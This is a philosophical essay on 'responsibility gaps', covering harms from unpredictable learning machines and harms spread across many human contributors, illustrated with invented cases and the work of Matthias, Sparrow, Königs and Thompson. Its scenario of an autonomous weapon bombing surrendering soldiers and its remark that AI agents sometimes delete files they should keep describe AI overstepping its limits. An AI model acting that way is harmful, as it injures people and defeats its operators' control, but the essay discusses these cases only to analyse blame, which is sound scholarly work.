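# Two responsibility gaps in AI: unpredictable machines and dispersed human contributions

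## What responsibility requires and how it can be missing

A responsibility gap is a harm that seems to call for someone to answer for it, though no one meets the conditions for being responsible. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004 for machines that act in ways their manufacturers cannot foresee. An older literature starts from what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in 1980. So many people contribute to an outcome that it becomes hard to say who is responsible for it. Writers now use "responsibility gap", or sometimes "responsibility void", for both problems. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) lists several uses of these terms, including for the decisions of machines that lack moral agency and for the outcomes of group decision procedures for which no participant is individually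 responsible.

An autonomy gap is a responsibility gap that arises because a machine acted in a way its makers and users could not predict or control. A many-hands gap arises because many people contributed to a harm, but none of them contributed, knew or controlled enough to be responsible for it.

A harm without a culprit is not always a responsibility gap. If a storm destroys a house after everyone has taken reasonable precautions, the owner may look for somebody to blame, but Da Silva notes in *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) that nobody in the debate thinks the owner is entitled to find one. Da Silva defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that can be assigned under theories of responsibility and the amount required by strong intuitions about the case. A gap can therefore be partial, since several people may each bear some responsibility for a disaster and the total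 may still be less than those intuitions require.

### The van and the bridge

Two invented cases isolate the two causes.

An engineer working alone designs, builds and trains a small driverless delivery van that keeps learning from the streets it drives. She is also its only owner and operator. She tests it for a year, more thoroughly than any rule or custom requires, and puts it on the road. Months later, the van encounters a pattern of reflections on wet tarmac that had not appeared in any test and that no colleague would have foreseen. It mounts the pavement and breaks a pedestrian's leg.

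A footbridge in a harbour town lifts for boats. A simple program that does not use machine learning rings a bell and raises the bridge 20 seconds later. Those 20 seconds are made up of a thousand pauses, one for each step of the machinery, and a different person looks after each step. All thousand people, for sensible reasons and without consulting each other, shorten their pause by a hundredth of a second. The wait falls to 10 seconds. An old man who needs 14 seconds to get off is still on the bridge when it lifts, and he falls and breaks his leg. A log shows who made every change. Anyone who read the whole program could have calculated the new wait by hand, but nobody had the job of doing so.

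### The conditions of responsibility

Philosophers list the conditions of moral responsibility slightly differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives two, control and knowledge, which are each necessary and together sufficient. The same encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act. Both lists presuppose a moral agent, and adding moral agency to the second list gives four conditions to check in each case.

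According to the encyclopedia entry *Moral Responsibility*, moral agency consists of certain powers and capacities that normal adults have and that animals and very young children lack. Machine autonomy, by contrast, is a system's ability to choose actions without specific human instruction, and a van can have plenty of it without acting on any thoughts or motives of its own. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reports as the standard view that AI systems are not moral agents, because they lack sentience, consciousness, understanding or the capacity to act for reasons of their own. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, adds that there is no point in calling something responsible if other people's reactions cannot affect it. Being able to be affected is not enough, however, since a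 dog feels pain and nobody holds it responsible for knocking over a vase. If the standard view is right, the van and the bridge program are not candidates for responsibility, but the engineer and the thousand editors still are.

The engineer plainly helped cause the injury. The bridge case is harder, because the man would still have fallen if any single one of the thousand edits had not been made. Porter and colleagues handle this with a test from legal theory, which counts as a cause any necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Any 601 of the edits are enough to bring the wait below 14 seconds, and every edit belongs to some set of 601 that would be insufficient without it. So all thousand editors count as causes of the fall. The test is deliberately broad, and Porter and colleagues insist that passing it only makes a person a candidate for blame.

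Control, the third condition, requires that a responsible person could have influenced or prevented what happened. The engineer had no control over the swerve, but whether that excuses her is disputed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a driver who knows that he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The chapter concludes that he is responsible, even though he had no control at the moment of the collision, because he knew of the risk, weighed it and chose to drive. It applies the same reasoning to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and to the owner of a self-driving car. The example shows that a person can be responsible without control at the moment of harm, but the driver still had control earlier, when he could have stayed at home. The engineer had earlier control too, since she could have kept the van in the garage.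 No bridge editor ever had control over what happened to the old man. Each had complete control over one pause, but leaving that pause alone would have changed nothing for him.

The engineer's responsibility depends mostly on the knowledge condition, which requires that a responsible person foresaw, or should have foreseen, what might happen. Philosophers disagree about how specific this foresight must be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that a person must have believed that an event of exactly this kind could follow, while others accept a more general belief that someone might get hurt. On the general reading, the engineer did foresee the harm, as everyone who builds vehicles does. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* leans toward this reading, arguing that a self-driving car can cause only so many kinds of accident and its users know what they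 are. But such general foresight cannot be enough for blame, or every careful carmaker would be to blame for every collision. It supports a duty to take care, which the engineer met. The exact failure may also be what van de Poel and Sand describe as a risk that people cannot discover until it has occurred. The handbook chapter itself accepts that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

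Ignorance is not always an excuse. The encyclopedia's example is John, who presses what he thinks is a light switch and starts a treadmill with Mary standing on it. If John threw away the instruction booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault and he is still to blame. This matters more for the bridge than for the van, because the facts about the bridge could have been found. But if trimming a hundredth of a second is routine, a duty to audit the other 999 editors seems a lot to ask of each one. An editor who had seen fifty colleagues doing the same thing would have a weaker excuse.

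In the van case, someone clearly caused the harm, but it is unclear whether they could have known it was coming. In the bridge case, it is unclear whether any one person contributed enough to the harm, and had enough control and knowledge, to be responsible for a broken leg.

### What the injured person might want

So far "responsible" has mostly meant open to blame, but the man with the broken leg may want other things more than blame. Culpability is being a fair target of blame. Answerability is owing others an explanation or justification, whether or not one is to blame. Liability is owing compensation or facing a legal penalty. All three concern harm that has already happened. People also have forward-looking duties to prevent harm, many of which come with a role. For example, a laboratory scientist must check the glass tubes for cracks, whether or not a tube ever breaks.

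A person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Kiener argues that the driver is not to blame but is answerable, and that two facts are enough to make him so: he caused the death, and like all drivers he had an obligation to guard against such accidents. The parents can demand that he explain what happened and how he took care, and he would do them a further wrong if he shrugged the death off as bad luck. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees, because he thinks people answer for what reflects their judgment, and the accident does not reflect the driver's judgment. Kiener admits that his argument is not conclusive and offers it as the best explanation of what the driver owes the family.

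If Kiener is right, the engineer owes the pedestrian an explanation even though she is blameless, and the van case is a gap only in culpability. She need not be able to explain the van's inner workings. It might be enough to say, "I did everything I could, and it failed in a way I could not have foreseen." The bridge editors are answerable too if their work carried an obligation to guard against accidents on the bridge, and then the old man has a thousand people to question. Kiener thinks the real difficulty with AI is having too many answerable people, more than any lack of them.

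Answerability of this kind also differs from strict liability, the legal rule under which a person can owe compensation or face punishment regardless of their state of mind. Proof of due care protects the lorry driver from blame but not from strict liability.

### Four gaps, sorted by what is missing

Responsibility has several senses, so it can be missing in several ways. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody can legitimately be blamed, because AI has made prediction and control harder and so given people new and valid excuses. In a moral accountability gap, people lose the ability to explain their conduct to one another. The paper's example is a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because a deep-learning system produced it, and even the system's designers cannot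 fully follow how.

A public accountability gap arises when public bodies cannot explain their decisions to citizens. As agencies automate, discretion moves from case workers to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms. The writer Virginia Eubanks has described contractors to US states who could not or would not explain why their welfare software had made mistakes.

The active responsibility gap concerns duties to prevent harm. Some people do not recognise that they have such duties, like a technology manager who sincerely believes that side effects on users' privacy are not her business. Others know their duties but cannot carry them out because they lack training or cannot resist pressure; Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine soldiers whose superiors push them to use an AI weapon unlawfully. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* denies any gap in role responsibility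 and argues that unpredictable technology makes developers' duties heavier. This is compatible with an active responsibility gap, because people can have duties that they fail to see or are unable to act on.

Da Silva objects that the four gaps are not one phenomenon, since they have different causes and call for different solutions. A rule requiring explainable AI, for example, might improve public accountability without reducing the culpability gap. The objection is fair about remedies, but it also applies within the culpability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate that gap with an automated car that involves a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, other drivers whose data trained the system, a standards agency, a traffic authority and a licensing body. The car also learns, so its behaviour is hard to predict. The example thus combines many hands with an unpredictable machine,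 and they note that bureaucracies produced culpability gaps long before machine learning.

Their scheme sorts gaps by what is missing, so it puts the van and bridge cases in the same category. The distinction between autonomy gaps and many-hands gaps separates the two cases because it sorts gaps by what causes the absence. Better methods for finding odd behaviour in learning systems might have saved the pedestrian, but they would not have helped the man on the bridge, because the bridge's program behaved exactly as written.

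### Real, evidential and legal gaps

People also say that nobody is responsible when somebody is. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of stepping in chewing gum. Whoever dropped it is to blame but is long gone. This is an evidential gap, in which someone is responsible but nobody can identify them. In a real gap, there is no such person for an investigation to find. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes a separate concept, the "epistemic responsibility gap", for the difficulty of identifying who is to blame.

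AI can create evidential gaps in many ways. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions owners who hide their control of an autonomous agent behind anonymous shell companies, and software from a decentralized collective whose programmers each know little about how people will use it. The shell companies conceal a responsible person. With the collective, an investigator might trace every programmer and still find nobody to blame, which would make the gap real rather than evidential.

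The same handbook chapter classes the whole problem of many hands as evidential, using the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the design was poor. The chapter argues that several people were responsible and that the only question is how much each was. Da Silva, citing the philosopher Philip Pettit, reads the same disaster as a standard example of a possible responsibility gap, in which the individuals' shares add up to less than the deaths seem to demand. Both readings accept the same account of who did what, but they disagree about whether the individuals' shares add up to enough responsibility for the deaths. The chapter's reading is plausible for the ferry, because leaving the doors open was a serious failing by identifiable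 people. It does not carry over to every case of many hands, since the bridge program has no obvious culprit even though its log records everyone involved and everything they did.

In a legal gap, someone is responsible but the law does not hold them to account. The ferry may be an example, since the official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy and yet, in Pettit's account, the courts penalised no one in proportion. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that the law cannot hold an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools, with little supervision) responsible for what it does, because the agent lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity. It argues that the law cannot hold the developer responsible either, because the developer could not predict the agent's behaviour. If the developer really could not predict it, the developer is morally excused as well, and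 the gap is not merely legal. The gap would be purely legal if the engineer had seen her van twitch at wet reflections during testing and released it anyway, in a country whose statutes did not cover learning vehicles. She would be to blame but would face no penalty.

The law can also hold someone liable who is not morally responsible. A country with strict liability for driverless vehicles could make the careful engineer, who did nothing wrong, pay for the injury to the pedestrian's leg. A court's verdict for or against liability is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone was morally responsible.

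## How an unpredictable machine can leave nobody to blame

The careful engineer can say that nobody could have foreseen what her van would do. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias turned that excuse into a general argument. People are responsible only for what they control, and they can control a machine only if they can predict what it will do. Nobody can predict in detail what a learning machine will do, and the machine itself cannot be blamed. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

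### From control to prediction

Matthias takes his notion of control from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. A person has control only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action, can decide freely and can choose among alternatives. Control in this sense includes most of what the previous section divided into control and knowledge.

The link between control and prediction comes from the way people already divide responsibility for machines. An operator who runs a machine as its maker specified is responsible for the results, but the maker is responsible if the machine departs from the specification. Matthias thinks this is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and so control passes to her. The manual can be unwritten. Everybody knows how a candle behaves, so a man who burns his house down with one is responsible for the fire, but the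 manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Sometimes nobody is responsible for an accident. Matthias imagines a NASA technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Neither the technician nor anybody else is responsible, so society absorbs the loss.

Matthias then traces how programmers gave up control in stages. A programmer who writes a conventional program line by line can inspect, explain and correct every instruction, so she is responsible for every error. An expert system searches its stored rules in an order she may not know, but she can still read the rules and fix them. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of weights that nobody can read directly, so she has to infer what it has learned by testing it. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves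 by trial and error, can continue while the system is in use. The system then changes after it has been tested, and errors are part of how it learns. In genetic programming, simulated evolution produces the program, and the programmer does not know the code. An autonomous agent may also act where its creator cannot see it, and she may hear of a fault long after she could have stepped in.

One of his examples is a lift system in an office tower that adapts to the traffic in the building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove mathematically that waiting times will converge on the best possible average, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

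Matthias does not think people can give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot explore planets, control traffic or diagnose disease. He concludes that law and moral practice will have to find a way to deal with the gap.

Two of Matthias's examples raise doubts about his argument. One is a program that looks for lung cancer in images of cells. Its designers made it err towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse, and Matthias concludes that the programmer is not responsible when a healthy patient gets a frightening result. But those false alarms are the predictable outcome of a deliberate choice. The programmer's excuse is that she chose well, and that excuse would hold equally well if the program had never learned anything.

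Matthias's other case is the vehicle on Mars. When a technician steers it into the hole, he calls the loss an accident and finds no responsibility gap. He then imagines that the vehicle has a navigation system that learns and that it falls into a hole again. This time he finds a gap, although nobody is responsible in either version. He says that harms caused by learning machines offend our sense of justice, but he does not explain why people should not treat them as accidents too.

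### The surrendering soldiers

The harm is much harder to call an accident in a case that Sparrow (2007) describes in *Killer Robots*. An aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. There was no targeting error. The machine knew the situation fully and had reasons for what it did, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow looks for somebody to charge in the pilot's place and rules out the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine.

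The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they might not have been. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyers took on that risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

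The officer who sent the weapon into battle seems a better candidate for blame. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the deaths they cause. Sparrow grants that the comparison with artillery may hold if the weapon's autonomy only means that it is unpredictable. He thinks the comparison fails once the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer would then be held responsible for decisions she did not control.

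Sparrow argues that holding the machine itself responsible makes sense only if people could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. Docking its wages or damaging its parts would not be enough. Its suffering would have to move people as human suffering does, so that if they punished it and then found it innocent, they would feel they had wronged it and owed it something. A machine like that would be a moral person, so its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to fight.

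Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough that their officers do not control them but understand too little about morality to be responsible for what they do. He adds that a child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb would. Unlike Matthias, then, Sparrow thinks responsibility fails because something other than the officer made the choice, even if the officer could have predicted it fairly well. In his remark about artillery, Sparrow allows that an officer can be responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, which counts against Matthias.

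Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that somebody can be responsible for each death. This conclusion weakens his case for a responsibility gap, because if deploying the weapon is wrong, whoever deploys it anyway is open to blame, just as most people would blame an officer who armed children. The blame might be for the deployment rather than for the massacre.

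Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for the robots in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A general who accepts this responsibility may well owe explanations and compensation afterwards. It is less clear that accepting it can make her culpable, since someone who offers to take the blame for a friend's theft does not become a thief.

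### Königs's engineer

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, complains that nobody has specified when these gaps occur. He proposes that a gap occurs when (1) an autonomous system does something for which nobody, including the system itself, is responsible, and (2) the system's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible. The second condition excludes cases in which people have some unrelated excuse, such as a lack of free will. Königs uses "responsible" to mean open to blame or praise, so he is concerned with culpability. Unlike Da Silva's definition, in which a gap is a mismatch between theory and strong intuition, his does not require anybody to want a culprit.

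Königs then imagines an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate or reduce the risks. It injures bystanders. Königs specifies that she designed, programmed and operated the vehicle alone, to keep the problem of many hands out of the case. She could not control the vehicle once it had left or predict its behaviour precisely, but she is still plainly to blame because she should have tried to find out what might go wrong. The case against her would be even stronger if she had known that the risk was high or had wanted people to get hurt.

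Königs derives what he calls a plausibility constraint from this. A machine's autonomy never excuses carelessness or malice, so a gap can arise only where the harm is due to neither. Anyone who rejects the constraint has to say that the negligent engineer is blameless, which is very hard to believe. Showing that a gap exists within the constraint requires finding conduct that is blameless when an autonomous machine does the damage but would have been blameworthy had a conventional machine done it. Königs does not think anybody has described such conduct, although he does not rule out that it exists.

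An autonomy gap is hard to find because it depends on what the machine is compared with. Suppose the engineer who tested her driverless van for a year had instead built an ordinary van with the same care, and its steering had failed because of a flaw that no test could reveal. Nobody would be to blame for that either, so in this comparison the autonomy seems to make no difference. But a human driver who mounted the pavement because of a reflection might well be to blame for not paying attention, and the driverless van has no such person. The best candidate for an autonomy gap is therefore a harm that occurs after people have carefully handed a machine a task that others used to perform and be responsible for.

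Königs reports that the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich builds this comparison into his definition of a gap. On his definition, a gap exists when a machine without moral agency does something for which nobody is responsible, but a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. Königs objects that the answer depends on which human one imagines, since some drivers would have had a good excuse. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, ask why the standard should be an adult. Young children also lack moral agency, and nobody thinks something has gone wrong when a small child escapes blame. These are good objections to using the comparison as proof that somebody ought to be to blame. But the comparison still helps explain why the injured pedestrian looks for a culprit, because a few years earlier there might have been one.

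Any remaining gap also shrinks with experience. After the van's crash, an engineer who does not test for reflections on wet tarmac is careless. Königs admits that it is hard to say how much care is enough when a technology is new, and he expects people to blame some engineers too much and others too little. He regards this as a difficulty in working out who is responsible, which can arise even when somebody is responsible.

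### Foreseeing a rate of failure

Although the engineer could not have predicted this crash, she could have estimated how often vans like hers would crash. Suppose a company builds a fleet of them and drives 1 million test kilometres without a failure. Assume that every kilometre carries the same small chance *p* of failure, whatever happened on the others. The chance of a clean test is then (1 − *p*)^1,000,000, which is very close to e^(−1,000,000*p*). If *p* were 3 in a million, this would be e^(−3), or about 5%, and any higher failure rate would make a clean test even less likely. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 per million kilometres.

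If the fleet then drives 100 million kilometres, the company should allow for up to about 300 failures. The true number may be much lower, because a perfect van would also have passed the test. A single van that drove 10,000 kilometres a year would have at most about a 3% chance of failing in a given year. To lower the bound to one expected failure over the fleet's 100 million kilometres, the company would need about 300 million test kilometres without a failure. The company cannot tell from any of these figures where or when a van will crash, or whom it will hit.

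Matthias considers statistical prediction in a footnote and rejects it. He writes that knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee against errors, and so does not help to settle who is responsible. This sets the standard too high. A company that makes brakes cannot guarantee that none will fail, but people still hold it responsible for keeping the failure rate low. Matthias's point about learning in use is a stronger objection. The bound of 3 per million depends on the vans on the road behaving like those in the test. If they keep learning, or if the streets change, the company has to keep testing or stop relying on the figure.

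Suppose the figure is accurate and every failure injures somebody. If the company could have halved the rate by adding a cheap sensor but didn't, it is to blame for about half the injuries, although nobody can say which half. Now suppose no such improvement was available and human drivers would have injured 500 people over the same distance. The company foresaw up to 300 injuries and was still right to send out the vans. It had the same knowledge of the rate in both cases, so foreseeing a rate cannot be enough for blame. Blame also depends on whether the company was justified in taking the risk.

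Answerability requires less than culpability. The company chose to accept a certain rate of injury, and anyone injured can reasonably ask why it thought that rate acceptable and why it stopped testing when it did. In Kiener's view, the company is answerable simply because it caused the harm and had a duty to guard against it. Liability is even easier to justify. Königs doubts that it is always unjust to make blameless people pay for damage they have caused, and a company that can estimate how many injuries it will cause can also set aside money for them. The only gap that could remain is in culpability, and only if the risk was worth taking.

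### Control over a risk

Himmelreich uses the same distinction between a risk and a particular harm to argue that commanders are responsible for autonomous weapons. Vallor and Vierkant (2024) cite him in *Find the Gap* for what they call the most obvious reply to Matthias, which is that whoever deploys a system they know is unpredictable is responsible for the result, because they could have chosen not to use it.

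In Himmelreich's example, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. She had no control over whether it bombed those soldiers, since in slightly different circumstances the same order would have led to a different target or to none. But she did control whether there was any risk of such a bombing, because without her order the drone would have stayed on the ground. Himmelreich compares her to a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer cannot escape responsibility on the grounds that he had no control over which of them died.

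The killer meant somebody to die. Himmelreich accepts this difference and turns to the head of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The rescue fails, and the climber and one ranger die. The head of the team has to answer for the decision to take the risk, but is to blame only if it was negligent or reckless. Himmelreich thus shows that Matthias was wrong to infer from a lack of control over the particular harm that nobody is responsible at all. A careful commander is still answerable but may be blameless, so Himmelreich ends up close to Königs on culpability.

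Vallor and Vierkant report a common reply to the advice not to use unpredictable machines. As these systems become safer and more useful overall, people lose more by refusing to use them. In the fleet example, keeping the vans in the garage would mean 200 extra injuries.

### Denying the gap

Daniel Tigard thinks there is no responsibility gap, and Danaher (2022) summarises his reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If responsibility for what a machine did can be traced to a person, that person is responsible. If it cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame, it is a mistake to demand a culprit. In either case there is no gap. Matthias reasons in much the same way about the technician and the Mars vehicle.

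Calling the demand for a culprit a mistake may remove the gap under Da Silva's definition, but not under Königs's. When nobody is responsible because of a machine's autonomy, both of Königs's conditions hold whether or not the demand is a mistake. Under Da Silva's definition, the gap disappears only if the intuition that somebody should be responsible is not strong, or if people give it up on reflection. That may be true in the case of the van, but it is much harder to believe in the case of the surrendering soldiers.

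Vallor and Vierkant partly agree with Tigard and add evidence from psychology that people often do not know why they act as they do and may invent reasons afterwards. In one experiment they mention, subliminal exposure to a national flag led participants to vote for more centrist parties, although researchers dispute how well such findings replicate. Vallor and Vierkant argue that if imperfect knowledge and control removed responsibility, hardly anybody would be responsible for anything. The comparison has a limit, because the engineer's excuse is that she did not know what a separate object would do in a situation nobody had thought of, and that excuse holds even if she knew her own motives.

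Vallor and Vierkant argue that the real problem is a lack of mutual vulnerability, rather than the machine's unpredictability. Blame and resentment help make people more responsible because people are vulnerable to one another. A machine has no feelings for blame to affect. The people behind the machine could be vulnerable in this way, but large organisations often shield them from those they harm.

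Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, some harms are blameless, and for the rest the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. They compare this to blaming a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car but could have decided earlier not to drive. They also argue that the concept of a responsibility gap is incoherent, and set out the argument step by step in a 2024 paper. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent has done, but there is no human anyone can blame. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to assign it, and there can only be a reason to do something if it is possible to do it. It must therefore be possible to assign blame wherever it is fitting, so the definition contradicts itself.

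The argument appears valid, but it refutes only definitions that include the claim that blame is fitting. Königs's definition does not include it, and neither does Da Silva's, since a strong intuition can conflict with a theory even if the intuition is wrong.

More usefully, they propose that people should worry about control gaps, which exist when an agent has less control than it morally ought to have. An unacceptable level of risk indicates a control gap. A drunk driver has one, but a sober driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes does not, however terrible the crash. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people, since designers might be able to remove flaws that people cannot help having. Those who build, maintain and regulate a machine have a duty to close any control gap.

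For the fleet, this means deciding whether 3 failures per million kilometres is acceptable for a driverless van. If the rate is too high, the vans have a control gap that the company has a duty to fix, and the company may be to blame for the injuries if it does not. If the rate is acceptable, each injury is an accident. This approach gives the company something to do before anybody gets hurt, unlike a search for a culprit. But the disagreement about the careful engineer remains after the change of concept. Both sides agree on every fact about her, including her innocence, but Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call the pedestrian's injury a blameless accident, while a believer in autonomy gaps would call it a harm for which nobody is to blame because a machine was unpredictable.

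In 2025 Veluwenkamp proposed replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones: the epistemic gap mentioned in the previous section and what he calls "control misalignments".

Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, published in February 2025, attributes the continuing dispute to a disagreement about what makes people responsible. Some philosophers think that people are responsible because of facts about them, such as what they knew and controlled, and that blame should follow those facts. Others, following P. F. Strawson, think that practices of holding people responsible come first and determine who is responsible. Matthias and Sparrow belong to the first group, so they have to conclude that responsibility is missing when the required knowledge and control are missing. Philosophers in the second group can say that practices have always changed and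 can change again to cover machines. Oimann and Tollon found no author who belongs to the second group and also believes in the gap. This helps explain why the two sides fail to address each other's arguments, but some philosophers who deny the gap, such as Himmelreich, also start from control and disagree with Matthias about how much of it commanders have.

### Whether a gap would matter

If a machine's autonomy sometimes leaves nobody to blame, a common worry is that people who cannot be blamed will stop taking care. Königs replies that, under his constraint, careless people still face blame, demands for compensation and punishment, so they have as much reason to take care as before. He is right about carelessness, but the threat of blame gives a company no reason to do more than due care requires.

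Königs also answers Sparrow's claim that killing when nobody is responsible violates the rules of just war. Those rules require armies to attack only military targets, keep unintended harm in proportion and use the least harmful means that will work, and an army can do all three even if nobody is responsible for what its weapons do. Sparrow also argues that killing an enemy when nobody can be responsible for the death treats that enemy like vermin. Königs thinks there are other ways to show respect, such as a monument or a minute's silence, and that the best way is to avoid killing civilians, which might even require autonomous weapons. This reply is strong if the weapons do kill fewer civilians. But a minute's silence would not tell a dead soldier's family who was responsible and why, which Sparrow thinks they are entitled to know.

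Danaher raised a different worry in 2016, the retribution gap. People want to punish somebody for serious harm, but when a machine causes it, there may be nobody who deserves punishment. He feared that this would damage trust in the legal system. His gap covers more cases than Königs's because he thinks negligence alone does not deserve retribution, so even the engineer who tested nothing might not deserve it. Königs replies that if negligence never deserves retribution, the machine's autonomy is not what excuses the engineer. He also finds it odd to wish for more guilty people in order to satisfy the desire to punish.

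By 2022 Danaher had come to think that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A choice is tragic when every option leaves a moral obligation unmet. A doctor with time to save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80, has to fail one of them and may carry the burden of that choice for years. People cope by telling themselves that the choice was not tragic, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences. Someone else who takes over the choice takes on its burden too. Handing it to a machine may spare everybody, but only if people accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome in the way the doctor would have been.

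Danaher makes this claim only for some choices, and admits that some designs make tragic choices harder. A triage program needs criteria, and a hospital committee that has to decide in advance how much a patient's age should count takes on the doctor's burden for every future patient. Danaher's case also has little to do with prediction, since the committee could know exactly what the program would do with the two patients. His view that a gap is not necessarily a problem also appears in the 2025 handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*.

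### How well the argument fits present AI agents

Matthias wrote about lifts and robot pets, but AI agents built on large language models fit much of his description. Vallor and Vierkant list several sources of unpredictability in learning systems: large, opaque models, chance in their outputs, and complicated interactions with their surroundings and other systems. An agent that searches the web, writes code and exchanges messages with other agents is unpredictable in all of these ways, and it often works where its maker is not watching.

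Matthias's argument fits language-model agents less well in one respect, because its strongest case was a machine that keeps learning in use, so that no test describes it for long. Developers usually release a language model with fixed weights, and much of what an agent learns on the job is stored in notes and files that people can read. A tester can run the same model on a task thousands of times and put a bound on its failure rate, as with the vans. The bound is reliable only to the extent that the test matches the work the agent later does, and the match is often poor for agents that take on almost any task.

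People can also foresee many of the ways agents fail. Vallor and Vierkant point out that generative language models routinely make up falsehoods, and often do so when asked to explain their own mistakes. A firm that lets an agent send customers unchecked legal advice cannot claim to be surprised by an invented precedent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discussed in the previous section, bases its responsibility gap on developers being unable to predict what an agent will do. That inability is plausible for a particular act but much less so for a kind of act. A developer may not know which file an agent will delete next, but can know that agents sometimes delete files they should keep.

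Vallor and Vierkant add that even the most advanced autonomous systems typically need extensive human support to keep working. Matthias's programmer loses control when the machine leaves her workshop, but the company behind a present-day agent can usually read its logs, restrict its tools or withdraw it. If the company ignores a warning in those logs, Königs's constraint applies and the agent's unpredictability does not excuse the company.

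## How many small contributions can leave nobody to blame

The harbour bridge did exactly what it was programmed to do, so unpredictability cannot explain why nobody seems to be to blame for the old man's fall. The explanation must be the number of people involved. Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) is about the many officials who contribute to a government policy. Philosophers of the time tended to picture a leader agonising alone over a moral dilemma. In *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), a later version of the essay, Thompson complains that this picture leaves out how modern government works.

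### Blaming the leader or blaming everyone

A common response is to blame the person at the top of the hierarchy, who often could not have prevented the harm. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, adds that political leaders who publicly "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and that the gesture often cuts short the search for the people who made the mistakes.

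Another response is to blame the whole organisation, but this alone does not distinguish the official who argued against a disastrous policy from the one who pushed it through. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, does not object to fining or condemning organisations, but he objects to stopping there, because individual members still suffer from the penalties and individual officials still have to carry out the reforms.

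Thompson proposes instead to hold people personally responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. These conditions are close to the familiar ones of causation, knowledge and control. His distinctive claim is that officials' excuses fail more often than people suppose.

One common excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." In a large organisation this is often true, because one official can easily replace another. But if the excuse works for one official, it works for each of the replacements, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson treats this as a reason to reject the excuse. Somebody who believes in many-hands gaps could reply that perhaps nobody is responsible. A simpler reason the excuse is weak is that a guard who shoots a prisoner has killed him, even if another guard was about to fire. There may be exceptions.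 Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of anonymous student notes on the 1980 article, mentions the Nazi officer Gerstein, who stayed in his post so that nobody worse would get it.

Officials also plead ignorance. Thompson replies that an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake she didn't foresee, if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. If an oil company rewards drilling teams for finishing quickly, its managers should expect some teams to skip safety checks. And officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their options. Even if regulators had to let oil companies drill in deep water, they could have required the companies to spend more on safety.

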